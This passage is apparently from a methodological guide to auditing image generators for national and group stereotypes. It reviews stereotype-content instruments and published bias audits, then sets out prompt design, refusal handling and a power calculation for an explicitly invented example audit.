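Most of the predictions in the table held. The exception was poor and homeless people, who attracted more contempt (2.50) than any other cluster but even more pity (3.39). An auditor who finds low scores on both dimensions should therefore ask about emotions rather than assume contempt.

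The BIAS map concerns how people tend to behave towards real groups. Its results do not show that seeing a cold-looking generated face makes anyone harass a real person.

### Which dimensions would people choose?

Every participant in an SCM study answers questions about warmth and competence, so the results can't show whether people would have thought of those dimensions themselves. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) made this objection in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*. Across seven studies with 4,451 participants, they looked for the dimensions that people use without prompting. They mainly asked people to arrange groups in a space by similarity, without telling them how to judge it, and then worked out which rated qualities best explained the distances between groups.

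People distinguished social groups along two dimensions, agency or socioeconomic success (A) and conservative or progressive beliefs (B). Communion (C), which is close to warmth, was not a separate dimension because it depended on the other two. *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology* (Koch, 2016) explains that people see groups that are average on A and B as high in communion, and extreme groups, such as managers, homeless people, punks and religious people, as low.

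The beliefs dimension is useful for auditing pictures of nationalities because it measures an impression that the SCM scales miss. Alsudais counted traditional clothing across 206 countries, and a viewer may well conclude that someone in traditional clothes holds traditional views. Viewers could rate a Saudi woman in a picture as both very competent and very friendly, and still all see her as deeply conservative.

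#### Letting people use their own words

Nicolas and colleagues think both models are too narrow. They argue that the SCM starts from a theory, and that although the ABC model's arrangement task is open, its researchers can interpret the result only with qualities they chose to have rated. Neither method shows how much of a stereotype it has missed.

In their first study, they instead showed 400 Americans six group names each, from a pool of 43 that included "CEOs", "vegans" and "undocumented immigrants", and asked them to type six characteristics that came to mind for each group. The researchers matched the answers to dictionaries, which are lists of words about a topic. For instance, "friendly" is in the sociability dictionary and "wealthy" is in the status dictionary. The dictionaries covered 86.4% of the answers.

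| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Morality (a part of warmth) | 18.5% |
| Sociability (a part of warmth) | 16.2% |
| Ability (a part of competence) | 15.7% |
| Assertiveness (a part of competence) | 14.1% |
| Emotion | 9.3% |
| Status | 9.0% |
| Appearance | 7.0% |
| Health | 4.8% |
| Beliefs | 4.2% |
| Deviance (how unusual the group is) | 3.1% |
| Geography, including foreignness | 1.2% |

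An answer can count under more than one topic, and the table leaves out a few small topics. The SCM fits these results well. Its two dimensions cover the four most common topics, and people often mentioned warmth without being asked about it, which fits poorly with the ABC model's claim about communion. But the SCM does not cover health, emotion or appearance. Ratings of warmth, competence, status and beliefs explained 47.5% of the variation in overall evaluations, and adding the full content of people's answers raised this to 54.5%.

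The result is less independent of the SCM than it may look, because Fiske co-wrote both papers. The coding method also matters, since participants who sorted their own answers into categories put far fewer under morality than the dictionaries did. Few of the 43 groups were nationalities, so geography might be much more common in answers about "Indians" or "Nigerians".

The disagreement is partly about what makes a dimension important. People sorting groups by similarity tend to use the most visible differences, such as wealth or religion, while someone deciding whether to trust a stranger cares more about warmth. *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, lists six dimensions in common use: morality, friendliness, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs.

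Nicolas and colleagues provide two scale items for each of these six dimensions, so an auditor's questionnaire needs only 12 items: trustworthy and honest; friendly and sociable; competent and skilled; confident and assertive; wealthy and high-status; and traditional and conservative. Each pair had an alpha of at least .76.

### Direction and representativeness

Open answers also show differences that don't appear on rating scales. Americans rate doctors and nurses about equally, as very warm and very competent, but when they describe the two groups in their own words, they mostly mention the competence of doctors and the warmth of nurses.

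Nicolas and colleagues therefore separate two properties of a stereotype. Direction is whether the stereotype lies at the high or the low end of a dimension. Representativeness is how much of the stereotype is about that dimension at all, whichever end it lies at. With open answers, both are easy to calculate:

direction = (high words − low words) / all words about the dimension

representativeness = words about the dimension / all words

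Suppose viewers describe one generated man as "friendly, poor, religious, old" and another as "friendly, kind, honest, generous". Both have a direction of 1 for warmth, because every warmth word is positive, but representativeness is 1/4 for the first man and 4/4 for the second. If the first man had been called "unfriendly" instead of "friendly", his direction would drop to −1 and his representativeness would still be 1/4. A dimension that nobody mentions has a representativeness of zero and no direction.

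The distinction affects how people judge a group overall. When none of a participant's three answers about a group concerned competence, a standardised one-point rise in rated competence went with a rise of 0.18 in the overall evaluation. When all three did, the rise was 0.32. For warmth, the figures were 0.34 and 0.43.

Direction and representativeness are also largely separate in language models. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked ChatGPT for the characteristics that people associate with various groups. Direction explained only about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. For example, ChatGPT rated Christians and Hindus as about equally warm but used more warmth words for Christians.

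This could easily happen with pictures. A developer might make generated Indians look as competent as generated Germans, and the rating scales would then show no gap. Viewers might still talk about engineering when they see the Germans and about religion when they see the Indians.

### Reaction times, humanity and imagined faces

Some instruments measure what people think without asking them directly. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly people sort words. Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues (2024) used a version with a single group in *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens*. In one block, participants pressed the same key for words about immigrants and for bad words such as "poison". In another, words about immigrants shared a key with good words such as "friends". Participants who were faster in the first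 block got a more negative score, after an adjustment for how much their speed varied.

An audit needs to score images, but the Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores the person taking it. The test could still show whether a panel of raters starts out with negative associations. Researchers have also adapted it to score images automatically, which a later section covers.

Blatant dehumanisation scales are much more direct. In the most familiar one, people see a row of silhouettes, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and place a group on a slider from 0 to 100. The scale could pick up an insult that ratings of warmth and competence would miss, since a person can look cold and stupid but entirely human. Rating pictures of one's own compatriots this way is unpleasant, so an auditor should have a specific reason to suspect dehumanising images before using the scale.

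#### Drawing what people imagine

Reverse correlation comes closest to an image audit, because it produces pictures of stereotypes. Hutchings and colleagues used it to study how Americans imagine immigrants. They started with a grey face made by averaging the faces of many white men, and covered it with random visual noise that slightly changed its features. In each of 400 trials, a student saw two noisy versions and chose one. Half the students chose the face that looked more like an immigrant, and the other half chose the face that looked more like a natural-born US citizen. The researchers then averaged the noise from each student's choices and added it to the grey face to get a rough portrait of what that student had in mind.

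The 217 students produced 107 portraits of immigrants and 110 of citizens. The researchers then showed these portraits to 290 other people, who did not know what the faces were meant to represent.

| Rating | Imagined citizens | Imagined immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (1 to 7) | 4.49 | 4.16 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.52 |
| Categorised as white | 68% | 57% |

These differences are modest, and they nearly disappeared in a follow-up in which 225 students saw each portrait for 150 milliseconds before judging a different face. The students called that face "more competent" 60% of the time after seeing an imagined citizen and 59% after an imagined immigrant. Both experiments still found a bias against immigrants, even though the students who made the portraits had reported warm feelings towards immigrants, averaging about 79 on a scale from 0 to 99. Neither those feelings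 nor IAT scores reliably predicted how a student's portrait would look to others.

An image audit can copy the second half of this design almost unchanged, with a text-to-image model in place of the students. Two of the precautions are also worth copying. The raters did not know which group a portrait represented, so they could not just report their beliefs about immigrants. The researchers also kept one portrait per student, because merging the portraits into a single "immigrant face" removes the variation within each group and can make a small difference look much larger. Merging 100 generated portraits of Mexicans into one composite would cause the same problem.

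The grey base face limits the method, since portraits built from an average white man's face show no clothes or background and are unlikely to look like women. Comparing them directly with generated pictures would make little sense, but an auditor could compare how raters judge the two.

### From the name of a group to a picture of a person

Katz and Braly thought the students agreed too closely to be relying on personal experience, and concluded that prejudice of this kind was "largely a matter of public attitude toward a race name or symbol". Most later research on stereotype content has also used group names. In an audit of an image generator, the questions are instead about one invented person with a particular face, age and clothing.

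Warmth and competence seem to apply to judgments of individuals as well as groups. Cuddy and colleagues find both dimensions in decades of research on how people judge individuals, including studies in which voters in the US and Poland rated political candidates. In another study they cite, two factors close to warmth and competence accounted for almost 90% of the variation in ratings of 300 trait words. Hutchings and colleagues found that raters could detect differences in competence and trustworthiness in blurry grey faces. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask about these qualities in a picture.

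A group's scores do not carry over in the same way. In early studies using the Stereotype Content Model (SCM), "Blacks" scored in the middle on both warmth and competence, which puzzled the researchers. When they split the group, students said that society sees Black professionals as more competent than warm and poor Black people as more warm than competent, by about half a point in each case. These two stereotypes had apparently cancelled out in the scores for the whole group. Poor white people got much the same stereotype as poor Black people.

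A picture always shows something like a subgroup, because "an Indian person" has to be drawn as young or old, rich or poor, a man or a woman. Most of the Indian people Midjourney generated were men who looked over 60. In four American samples, elderly people averaged 4.15 for warmth and 3.02 for competence, so viewers who rate Midjourney's pictures as warm but not very competent may be responding to age rather than nationality. The result is still a fair criticism of the model for producing mostly old men, but a developer would need to know that age was the cause. An auditor should therefore record age, apparent wealth and gender alongside the ratings.

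#### Rewriting the questions

"As viewed by society" makes no sense for a person whom society has never seen. There are at least three ways to replace it, and they measure different things:

- "How competent does this person look?" measures the rater's own impression of the picture.
- "How competent would most people in your country think this person is?" keeps some of the distance of the original wording, which may help raters to be frank.
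- "Judging by this picture, how competent are people from this country?" measures what a viewer might conclude about a nationality.

The last question comes closest to measuring a stereotype, but it requires telling raters the country. Their answers would then mix what the picture suggests with what they already believed. An auditor can separate the two by asking some raters about the country without showing them a picture. For the main comparison between countries, hiding the prompt and asking about the person, as Hutchings and colleagues did, is safer, although a flag or a famous building in the picture may still reveal the country.

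Some items can't be rewritten to fit a picture of one person. Raters can judge status by saying how wealthy a person looks, but it makes no sense to ask whether special breaks for one invented man would hurt "people like me." The SCM's prediction about competition and warmth therefore can't be tested directly with a set of pictures.

Nicolas and colleagues cite research in which participants who were not given a fixed list of options often described faces of mixed Black and white ancestry as Hispanic or Middle Eastern. Earlier studies had not offered those categories. An auditor who makes raters choose between "white", "Black" and "Asian" may therefore get percentages that don't match how the raters would have described the faces themselves.

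#### What an auditor has to test again

The reliability figures come from ratings of groups, so an auditor has to recalculate them for ratings of pictures. A smile might raise ratings of "friendly" but not "trustworthy", and the warmth items would then no longer belong in one scale. The section on comparing countries covers whether the items form the same scales in every country.

It also helps to include some pictures whose expected ratings are known in advance. Hutchings and colleagues used computer-generated faces designed to look especially competent or incompetent, or trustworthy or untrustworthy. If a panel can't tell such faces apart, we can't conclude anything when it also finds no difference between generated Germans and generated Nigerians.

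Another check is to have one panel rate the name of each country with the original SCM questions and another panel rate the pictures without knowing the country. A strong correlation between the ratings would suggest that the image model reproduces stereotypes people already hold. A weak correlation could mean either that the pictures do not reflect those stereotypes or that the scales do not work for pictures. The faces with known answers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

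Some evidence suggests that results for group names can differ from results for individuals. When Nicolas and Caliskan replaced group names with typical surnames, the language models did not always show the same patterns. That experiment used text, so it suggests only that image audits may find a similar difference. In-Mind's *Social Judgment* describes a study in which brain scans suggested that people viewing photographs saw members of the most despised groups as less human. Pictures may therefore trigger at least some group stereotypes, although brain activity is only indirect evidence of belief.

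The biggest gap is between people's impressions of a picture and their beliefs about a country. To test whether the pictures change those beliefs, an auditor needs an experiment that shows some people the stereotyped pictures and others a more varied set, then asks both groups the original Stereotype Content Model (SCM) questions about the nationality. If both groups give the same answers, the pictures may still be insulting, but the auditor has no evidence that they changed anyone's beliefs.

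### Matching the instrument to the question

For most audits, an open question followed by short scales for warmth and competence is a sensible start. The open question should come first, as it did in the studies by Nicolas and colleagues, because scale words like "friendly" and "competent" would otherwise influence the answers. The scales should be short because raters get tired. In the first SCM study, each participant gave 598 answers, and Fiske and colleagues suspected that some had rushed. They later used just two items per dimension (sincere and warm, confident and competent) and found much the same pattern in five new samples.

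An auditor who suspects that pictures make people look poor or old-fashioned can add the items for status and beliefs. The other instruments suit narrower questions.

| Question for the audit | Instrument | What the auditor still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Do people from one country look less friendly or less able than people from another? | SCM warmth and competence scales | That the items form reliable scales for pictures |
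| Do they look poorer or more traditional? | Status and beliefs items, based on the ABC model's dimensions | That "traditional" measures more than clothing |
| What do viewers notice that the auditor did not expect? | Open answers, coded with dictionaries | That the dictionaries cover words people use for pictures |
| Do the pictures reduce a nationality to one theme? | Representativeness, from the same open answers | That the theme comes from the nationality and not from the activity in the prompt |
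| Might the pictures encourage pity, envy or contempt? | SCM emotion scales, interpreted with the BIAS map | That feelings about a picture extend to real people |
| Do the pictures match traits that people already link to the country? | Adjective checklist, with one panel rating names and another rating pictures | That the adjectives are still current |
| Do the pictures resemble what people imagine? | Reverse correlation | That the base face does not decide the result |
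| Do the pictures make people look less than human? | Blatant dehumanisation scale | That a scale for groups works for one person |
| Do the raters themselves have negative associations? | IAT | That these associations affect their ratings |

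## Designing the prompts and the set of images

After choosing a questionnaire, an auditor can produce the pictures for it in two main ways. In a group-first design, the auditor names a nationality in the prompt and measures which traits people see in the picture. In a trait-first design, the auditor names a trait, as in "a poor person", and records which group the person in the picture seems to belong to.

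### What each design can show

The two designs can give very different results for the same group and trait. For example, a model might show a dark-skinned man in 10 out of 12 pictures of "a poor person", but make him look poor in only 1 out of 20 pictures when the prompt asks for a dark-skinned man. An auditor who wants both figures has to measure both, because each prompt produces its own set of people. In a real population, the auditor could calculate one figure from the other by looking up how many people are poor and how many are dark-skinned men.

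A trait-first design is good for finding out which groups are missing from a model's images. If every picture of "a competent person" shows a white man, researchers who always name a nationality in their prompts will not discover this. A group-first design is better for studying what users get when they name a group. It can show how a model portrays Nigerians, but not whether Nigerians appear when the prompt doesn't mention them.

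Nationality is especially hard to study trait-first because it is rarely visible. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in sets of three. One set describes a person near a bowl of spaghetti in a cosy kitchen, then an Italian in the same kitchen, then an American. Qwen-Image, an open model, generated the pictures, and two vision-language models (models that can describe or judge a picture) then classified each one by which of the two attributes it showed. In the 35 sets about nationality, one judge answered "neither" for 86% of the pictures whose prompts named no nationality, and the other did so for 93%. Even when the prompts named the nationalities, the judges recognised both members of a pair only 7% and 4% of the time.

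An auditor who counts nationalities in pictures of "a poor person" would mostly be counting visual clichés. They would recognise a Mexican in a sombrero, but probably not one in a T-shirt.

A prompt can also name both the group and the trait, to test whether the model follows it. Dai and colleagues did this for 11 kinds of stereotype. In scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of those for its opposite. It drew a man every time they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation". The researchers kept only the sets in which the neutral pictures already leaned towards the stereotype (1,831 of 4,705), so these rates don't describe prompts in general.

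*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prompts that describe two people from different groups and leave open which of them has a trait or causes a problem. Coders only have to work out which person is which, not guess a nationality from nothing. Across four commercial models, the stereotyped person had the trait or caused the problem in 25.9% of photos. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for four-panel comics.

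A higher stereotyped share in comics than in photos does not necessarily mean that the models are more biased when they draw comics. With English prompts, the stereotyped share for Google's Nano Banana 2 rose from 17% of photos to 45% of comics, but the share that reversed the stereotype also rose, from 10% to 36%. Most of its photos did not give anyone the role. Among the pictures that did, the stereotyped share was 63% for photos and 55% for comics.

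### Sixteen traits and three image generators

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) took the prompts for *A Friendly Face*, an early trait-first study, from the ABC model, whose dimensions are agency, beliefs and communion. They used 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as poor and wealthy for agency, traditional and modern for beliefs, and unfriendly and friendly for communion. In October 2022 they asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for a "portrait of a [trait] person". They generated 12 pictures for each of the 32 adjectives and 24 of "a person" with no adjective, for a total of 408 per system.

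Some of the ABC model's words did not work as prompts. "Cold", for example, could produce an image of someone who was physically freezing, so the researchers replaced it with "unfriendly".

The three researchers labelled the gender, skin colour and age of each person themselves, then compared the two ends of each dimension. They based their predictions on surveys of stereotypes in North America, which gave no reason to expect a link between gender and beliefs.

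| Prompts compared | Prediction | Midjourney | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agency against low | More men | As predicted | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| | Lighter skin | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| | Older | As predicted | Opposite | No clear difference |
| Progressive beliefs against conservative | Lighter skin | As predicted | No clear difference | As predicted |
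| | Younger | No clear difference | As predicted | As predicted |
| | None for gender | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| High communion against low | More women | As predicted | No clear difference | As predicted |
| | Lighter skin | No clear difference | Opposite | Opposite |
| | Older | Opposite | Opposite | No clear difference |

That makes 27 comparisons, of which 13 were significant at the 5% level. If the adjectives had no effect, about 1.4 (27 × 0.05) would be significant by chance. Fraser and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons. A common one divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.2% here. Readers can't tell which of the 13 results would pass that threshold, because Fraser and colleagues report only whether each result passed the 5% one.

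Still, 13 significant results are far more than the 1.4 expected by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. Their direction is a bigger problem, because eight matched the predictions and five contradicted them. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each, eight or more would have matched 29% of the time. The adjectives did change who appeared in the pictures, but North American stereotypes predicted the direction of those changes poorly.

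The most consistent result was for the word "poor", which tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three systems. This was not one of the 27 tests. Fraser and colleagues noticed it when they plotted the adjectives one by one, and they had only 12 pictures from each system. It is still more convincing than most patterns found this way, because the systems came from different companies.

Fraser and colleagues also describe some results as differences in "representativeness". They take the term from Nicolas and colleagues, who use it for how much of a group's stereotype concerns a dimension, but they apply it to the finding that DALL-E 2 drew more men than women at both ends of all three dimensions. This finding shows that men were the default, but not that viewers think mainly about agency or communion when they see a man. A trait-first design can't measure representativeness in the original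 sense, because the auditor has already chosen the trait.

### Success, warmth and competence in newer systems

*Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger trait-first study. Its prompts are drawn from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and each has a positive and a negative version, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Each of four newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, produced 50 pictures for each of the 140 prompts, for a total of 28,000.

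They sorted the pictures into types of scene and calculated how many types each model effectively used for a value:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each p is the share of pictures in one type. If 40 of 50 pictures show an office and ten show a stage, the effective number is 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5. A simple count would give 2, even though the office is four times as common. Sets of 50 pictures averaged 4.7 effective types, or 3.5 after the researchers merged scenes that differed only in details such as the person's gender. Of the pictures of "a successful person", 62.8% showed a man in a suit at an office desk.

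A trait-first audit needs prompts for both ends of each trait, because results from the positive end alone can mislead. Men made up 81.2% of the successful people and 86.7% of the creative ones, which on its own would suggest that the models associate men with good qualities. However, men made up 60.6% of people across all the positive prompts and 84.8% across the negative ones, so the models also usually showed men when prompted for people who lack a quality.

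De Rosa Palmini and colleagues recorded age and gender but not skin colour, so their results can't show whether "poor" still produces dark-skinned men. However, 47.5% of the pictures for the negative wealth prompt, "a poor person", contained signs of hardship such as ruins or tattered clothes.

In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) put the two dimensions of the Stereotype Content Model, warmth and competence, directly into their prompts. In March and April 2025 they asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL for a colour portrait photograph of "a person", "a warm person" or "a competent person".

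| Prompt | Women, DALL-E 3 | Women, Stable Diffusion XL | Women, Midjourney | Women, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| Warm person | 45.3% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| Competent person | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% | 23.4% |

Adding "warm" made almost no difference to the share of women, because the models already drew mostly women. Without the first row, the second would look like clear evidence of a stereotype about warm women. Adding "competent" raised the share of men from 26.6% to 76.6%. The article says this made men nine times more likely to appear, but nine is the ratio of the odds, and the probability roughly tripled.

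Weinmann and colleagues also ran a group-first study, with 384 pictures of "a man" and 384 of "a woman". They measured three cues that earlier research connects with low dominance or with attention to a person's body rather than their mind. Women smiled more intensely than men, tilted their heads further (7.7 degrees against 5.6 on average), and had faces that filled less of the picture (10% against 13%). But Midjourney's pictures showed no clear gender difference in head tilt, and Stable Diffusion's showed none in the share of the picture the face filled.

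Nobody rated how warm or competent these people looked. The measurements show that women and men differ in cues that could affect such ratings, but an auditor would need raters to find out whether the cues have that effect.

### Nationality prompts and full questionnaires

No published audit seems to have had panels answer a full SCM or ABC questionnaire about pictures made from nationality prompts. Several studies have done part of this. Hutchings and colleagues collected blind ratings of competence and trustworthiness, but for faces that students had imagined. In *Back to the Communities*, people judged generated pictures of their own cultures for cultural sensitivity rather than warmth and competence. Its Irish evaluators said they felt fairly positive about pictures of Irish families, but they also complained of accumulating "microaggressions", such as the alcoholic drinks in many of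 the pictures.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) is the largest related audit. It tested 27 image generators with eight nationalities and six broader groups, such as "Black" and "East Asian", but had people rate only attractiveness. An auditor who wants to measure warmth and competence therefore has to combine methods from several studies.

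### Choosing the words

#### The group

Prompts that name a nationality give different results from prompts that name the broader group it belongs to. Alvero and colleagues compared the two kinds of label using automated attractiveness scores. On both of their main measures, pictures of Koreans scored higher than pictures of East Asians, while those of Nigerians scored lower than those of Black people, Mexicans lower than Hispanic people, and Indians lower than South Asians. An auditor therefore can't use pictures of "a Black person" to draw conclusions about how a model portrays Nigerians.

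"A person from India" removes the ambiguity of "an Indian person", and "a person from South Korea" specifies which Korea. Alsudais used this form for all 206 nationalities.

The auditor also has to decide whether to specify gender. If half the prompts for each country ask for a woman and half for a man, gender can't explain a difference between countries. But the audit then can't show whom the model draws by default, which was one of the main problems when Midjourney drew Indian people as elderly men. For a first audit, it makes sense to leave gender open and record the apparent gender in each image.

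#### The scene

A plain prompt such as "a photo of a person from Mexico" is easy to repeat but may not predict what users get when they describe a scene. Dai and colleagues compared plain prompts with prompts that described one of two scenes, for 246 subjects. Their judge recognised one of the two attributes in 24.5% of the plain pictures, 33.3% of the pictures of the first scene and 19.6% of those of the second. Whether the pictures leaned towards the stereotype or its opposite also varied with the prompt.

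*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) used four open models to generate 66,240 pictures of people from 92 occupations in places related and unrelated to their work. The background and camera framing changed most, while typical clothes and tools often stayed the same. Alsudais's soccer players in traditional clothes suggest that the same can happen with nationalities. A cue that appears both when people cook and when they play soccer is better evidence of a link with their nationality than one that appears only when they cook.

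The scenes should be ordinary in every country, and the activity shown should not determine the ratings, as surgery might because almost anyone looks capable while performing it. Kolli and colleagues removed scenes that depended on the customs of one culture, but acknowledge that the remaining ones are centred on the United States and the West. Each picture should also show only one person, so that raters know who is meant when asked how friendly "this person" looks.

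#### The style

Most audits need to specify a style, because otherwise some systems return paintings or cartoons. Fraser and colleagues added "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a colour film, to their Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts. This gave them realistic photographs, but it could also make the images look like professional portraits.

An auditor should describe the style of image in the same words in every prompt. Alsudais asked for "a candid photograph" of joggers, "a candid, documentary-style photograph" of people on laptops and just "an image" of couples cooking. These differences make comparisons between activities less clear, but comparisons between countries are still fair because each country had the same five prompts.

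### Repeated pictures, refusals and records

The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so one picture says little about a prompt. Dai and colleagues measured how strongly each neutral picture leaned towards a stereotype and found that the scores from two random starting points correlated at 0.62. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k pictures from the correlation r between single pictures:

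reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three pictures this gives a reliability of 1.86 / 2.24 = 0.83, and for eight it gives 0.93. These figures apply only to that measure and describe how well the average represents one prompt. An average over eight pictures of Germans at a bus stop can be reliable for that prompt but still misrepresent how the generator depicts Germans in general.

Refusals can also distort the results. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions, and it refused 245 of the 1,831 neutral prompts all three times. GPT Image 2 refused only 0.3% of requests using the same prompts. If a system blocks the prompts most likely to produce an offensive picture, the remaining pictures will make it look better than it would without the filter. Refusals may also harm users who can't get a picture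 of someone from their own country. An auditor should decide in advance how many times to retry a refused prompt, and should report the refusal rate for each nationality.

Discarding pictures can also distort an audit's results. Weinmann and colleagues replaced 59 Midjourney pictures of men and women because of problems such as hidden faces, which was reasonable for measuring head tilt. In a nationality audit, however, if a model repeatedly covers the faces of people from one country, that pattern is a finding, and replacing the pictures would erase it.

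For every request, the auditor should save:

- the original prompt and, where the system returns it, the revised prompt
- the date, the model version and the settings
- the random seed, if the system allows one
- any error message

Saving the revised prompt is especially important because it cannot be recovered later. Collecting images on more than one date also helps. Weinmann and colleagues generated the second half of their images four weeks after the first, in case their results came from a brief change in one of the systems.

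### Age, smiles and attractiveness

Raters may give images of Brazilians higher warmth scores than images of Germans just because more of the Brazilians are smiling. How often people smile in the images also depends on the generator. In Weinmann and colleagues' pictures of men and women, everyone DALL-E 3 generated was smiling, compared with fewer than 1% of the people Midjourney generated. Age and apparent wealth can affect ratings in the same way as smiling.

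Attractiveness is a particular concern because people judge attractive faces to be more competent and trustworthy, according to earlier research cited by Alvero and colleagues. They asked every generator for people in eight occupations, without mentioning beauty, and scored 51,300 generated faces with three automated measures. Nigerians ranked last of the 14 groups on all three. On the two main measures, white people scored higher than Nigerians for all 27 generators, by 0.77 and 1.00 standard deviations on average. All 54 differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

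The automated measures could themselves favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces was much smaller in these photographs (0.23 and 0.38) than in generated images (0.61 and 0.74). After the researchers adjusted for age, skin lightness and about 40 other features, 77% and 88% of the gap between white people and Nigerians remained.

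However, these scores are only a rough guide to what people think. When 550 Americans rated 1,374 of the generated and real faces, their ratings correlated with the automated scores at only 0.48 to 0.61. Some recent systems no longer produce faces with higher automated attractiveness scores than real photographs, but the human raters found the generated faces more attractive for all 23 systems with enough rated pictures. The published human results compare six broad groups, not nationalities, so the result for Nigerians depends on the automated scores.

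#### Should an auditor adjust for these differences?

In a group-first audit, the auditor changes only the nationality in the prompt, so if people from one country smile less in the images, the country's name caused the difference. Differences in smiling or attractiveness are therefore part of how the system portrays the country. Treating them as confounds and removing their effects statistically could hide the problem that the audit is meant to find.

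It is better to report the unadjusted difference first, because that is what users see. An adjusted difference can then help explain it. If a gap in warmth disappears among pictures with similar smiles, a developer can try changing the facial expressions the model generates. The auditor could also generate a second set with prompts such as "a smiling 35-year-old person from Germany". That keeps age and expression more constant if the model follows the instructions. Dai and colleagues' results suggest it may not when the instructions contradict a strong default.

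Showing some raters only the face would help separate the effects of faces from those of clothes and backgrounds. Alvero and colleagues cropped out hair, clothing and background before people rated attractiveness. An audit of national stereotypes also needs uncropped pictures, because cropping would remove the turbans and run-down houses.

#### Effects on judgments of real people

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether generated faces change how people judge real ones. They asked 570 Americans to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw eight profiles with very attractive AI-generated faces, while others saw ordinary photographs or retouched versions of them. They mixed these with profiles of 12 other applicants, whose real photographs and qualifications were the same for everyone.

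| Judgment of the same 12 applicants | After ordinary photographs | After AI-generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Hireability (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 0.15 lower |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 0.17 lower |

The retouched photographs had no such effect. All three differences for AI-generated faces were significant after correction, but the researchers used preplanned one-sided tests. With two-sided tests and the same correction, only the difference in trustworthiness would remain significant. The researchers had also chosen AI faces that earlier raters found especially attractive (5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces), so ordinary generated pictures may have less effect.

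This is some of the evidence missing from the trait-first studies, since it concerns how pictures affect judgments of real people, though it covers attractive faces rather than national stereotypes. It is also a reason for auditors to show pictures in random order, because a rater who has just seen several very attractive people may judge the next person more harshly.

### An invented audit

The following audit and all its results in later sections are invented. The audit uses the same eight nationalities as Alvero and colleagues.

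| Part of the invented audit | Choice |
|---|---|
| Countries | Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Mexico, Nigeria, South Korea, United States |
| Prompt | "A candid photograph of one person from [country] [activity]" |
| Unmarked prompt | "A candid photograph of one person [activity]" |
| Scenes | Drinking coffee in a coffee shop; jogging in a park; shopping in a supermarket; waiting at a bus stop; working on a laptop at home |
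| Pictures | Eight for each prompt |
| Refusals | Up to three more attempts, with every refusal counted |
| Also recorded | Apparent age, gender and wealth; smiling; attractiveness; clothing |

Including the unmarked prompt, each scene has nine versions, so the audit needs 9 × 5 × 8 = 360 pictures, 40 for each country.

#### The smallest difference it can detect

Suppose that raters score each person's competence from 1 to 5 and the auditor averages their scores for each picture. Suppose also that these averages have a standard deviation of 0.6 among pictures from the same country. The standard error of the difference between two countries is then:

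0.6 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 0.134

The auditor wants the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The multipliers for these are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.80, so the smallest difference the audit can reliably detect is 2.80 × 0.134, or about 0.38 points.

This calculation treats the 40 pictures as independent, but eight pictures of Germans at a bus stop may look much alike. If pictures of the same country in the same scene correlate at 0.2, the variance of the country's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

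1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4

The 40 pictures then carry about as much information as 17 independent ones (40 / 2.4). The smallest detectable difference grows by a factor of √2.4, from 0.38 to 0.58. The 0.58 figure is still somewhat optimistic, because five scenes are very few for this approximation.

The same problem affects Fraser and colleagues' study. They compared 72 pictures at each end of the agency dimension, but each set of 72 came from only six adjectives. If the 12 pictures for each adjective had a correlation of 0.2, the 72 pictures would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Their test treated all the pictures as independent, so it may have produced more than 1.4 false positives on average.

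Adding more pictures of the same five scenes would not help much, because even with an unlimited number, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.48. The auditor could reach the same figure with no extra pictures by generating four pictures of each of ten scenes. Five scenes are easier to check and explain, but an auditor who can write ten good ones should use them.

An audit of this size can detect only fairly large differences. Hutchings and colleagues' imagined immigrants and citizens differed by 0.33 points in competence on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The invented audit would probably miss a difference that small, so finding no significant difference would not show that the system treats two countries equally.

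Nine sets of pictures make 36 possible pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would give an average of 1.8 false positives if there were no real differences. The invented audit therefore makes eight main comparisons on each scale, one between each country and the unmarked prompt. Dividing the 5% threshold by eight raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.58 to 0.74.

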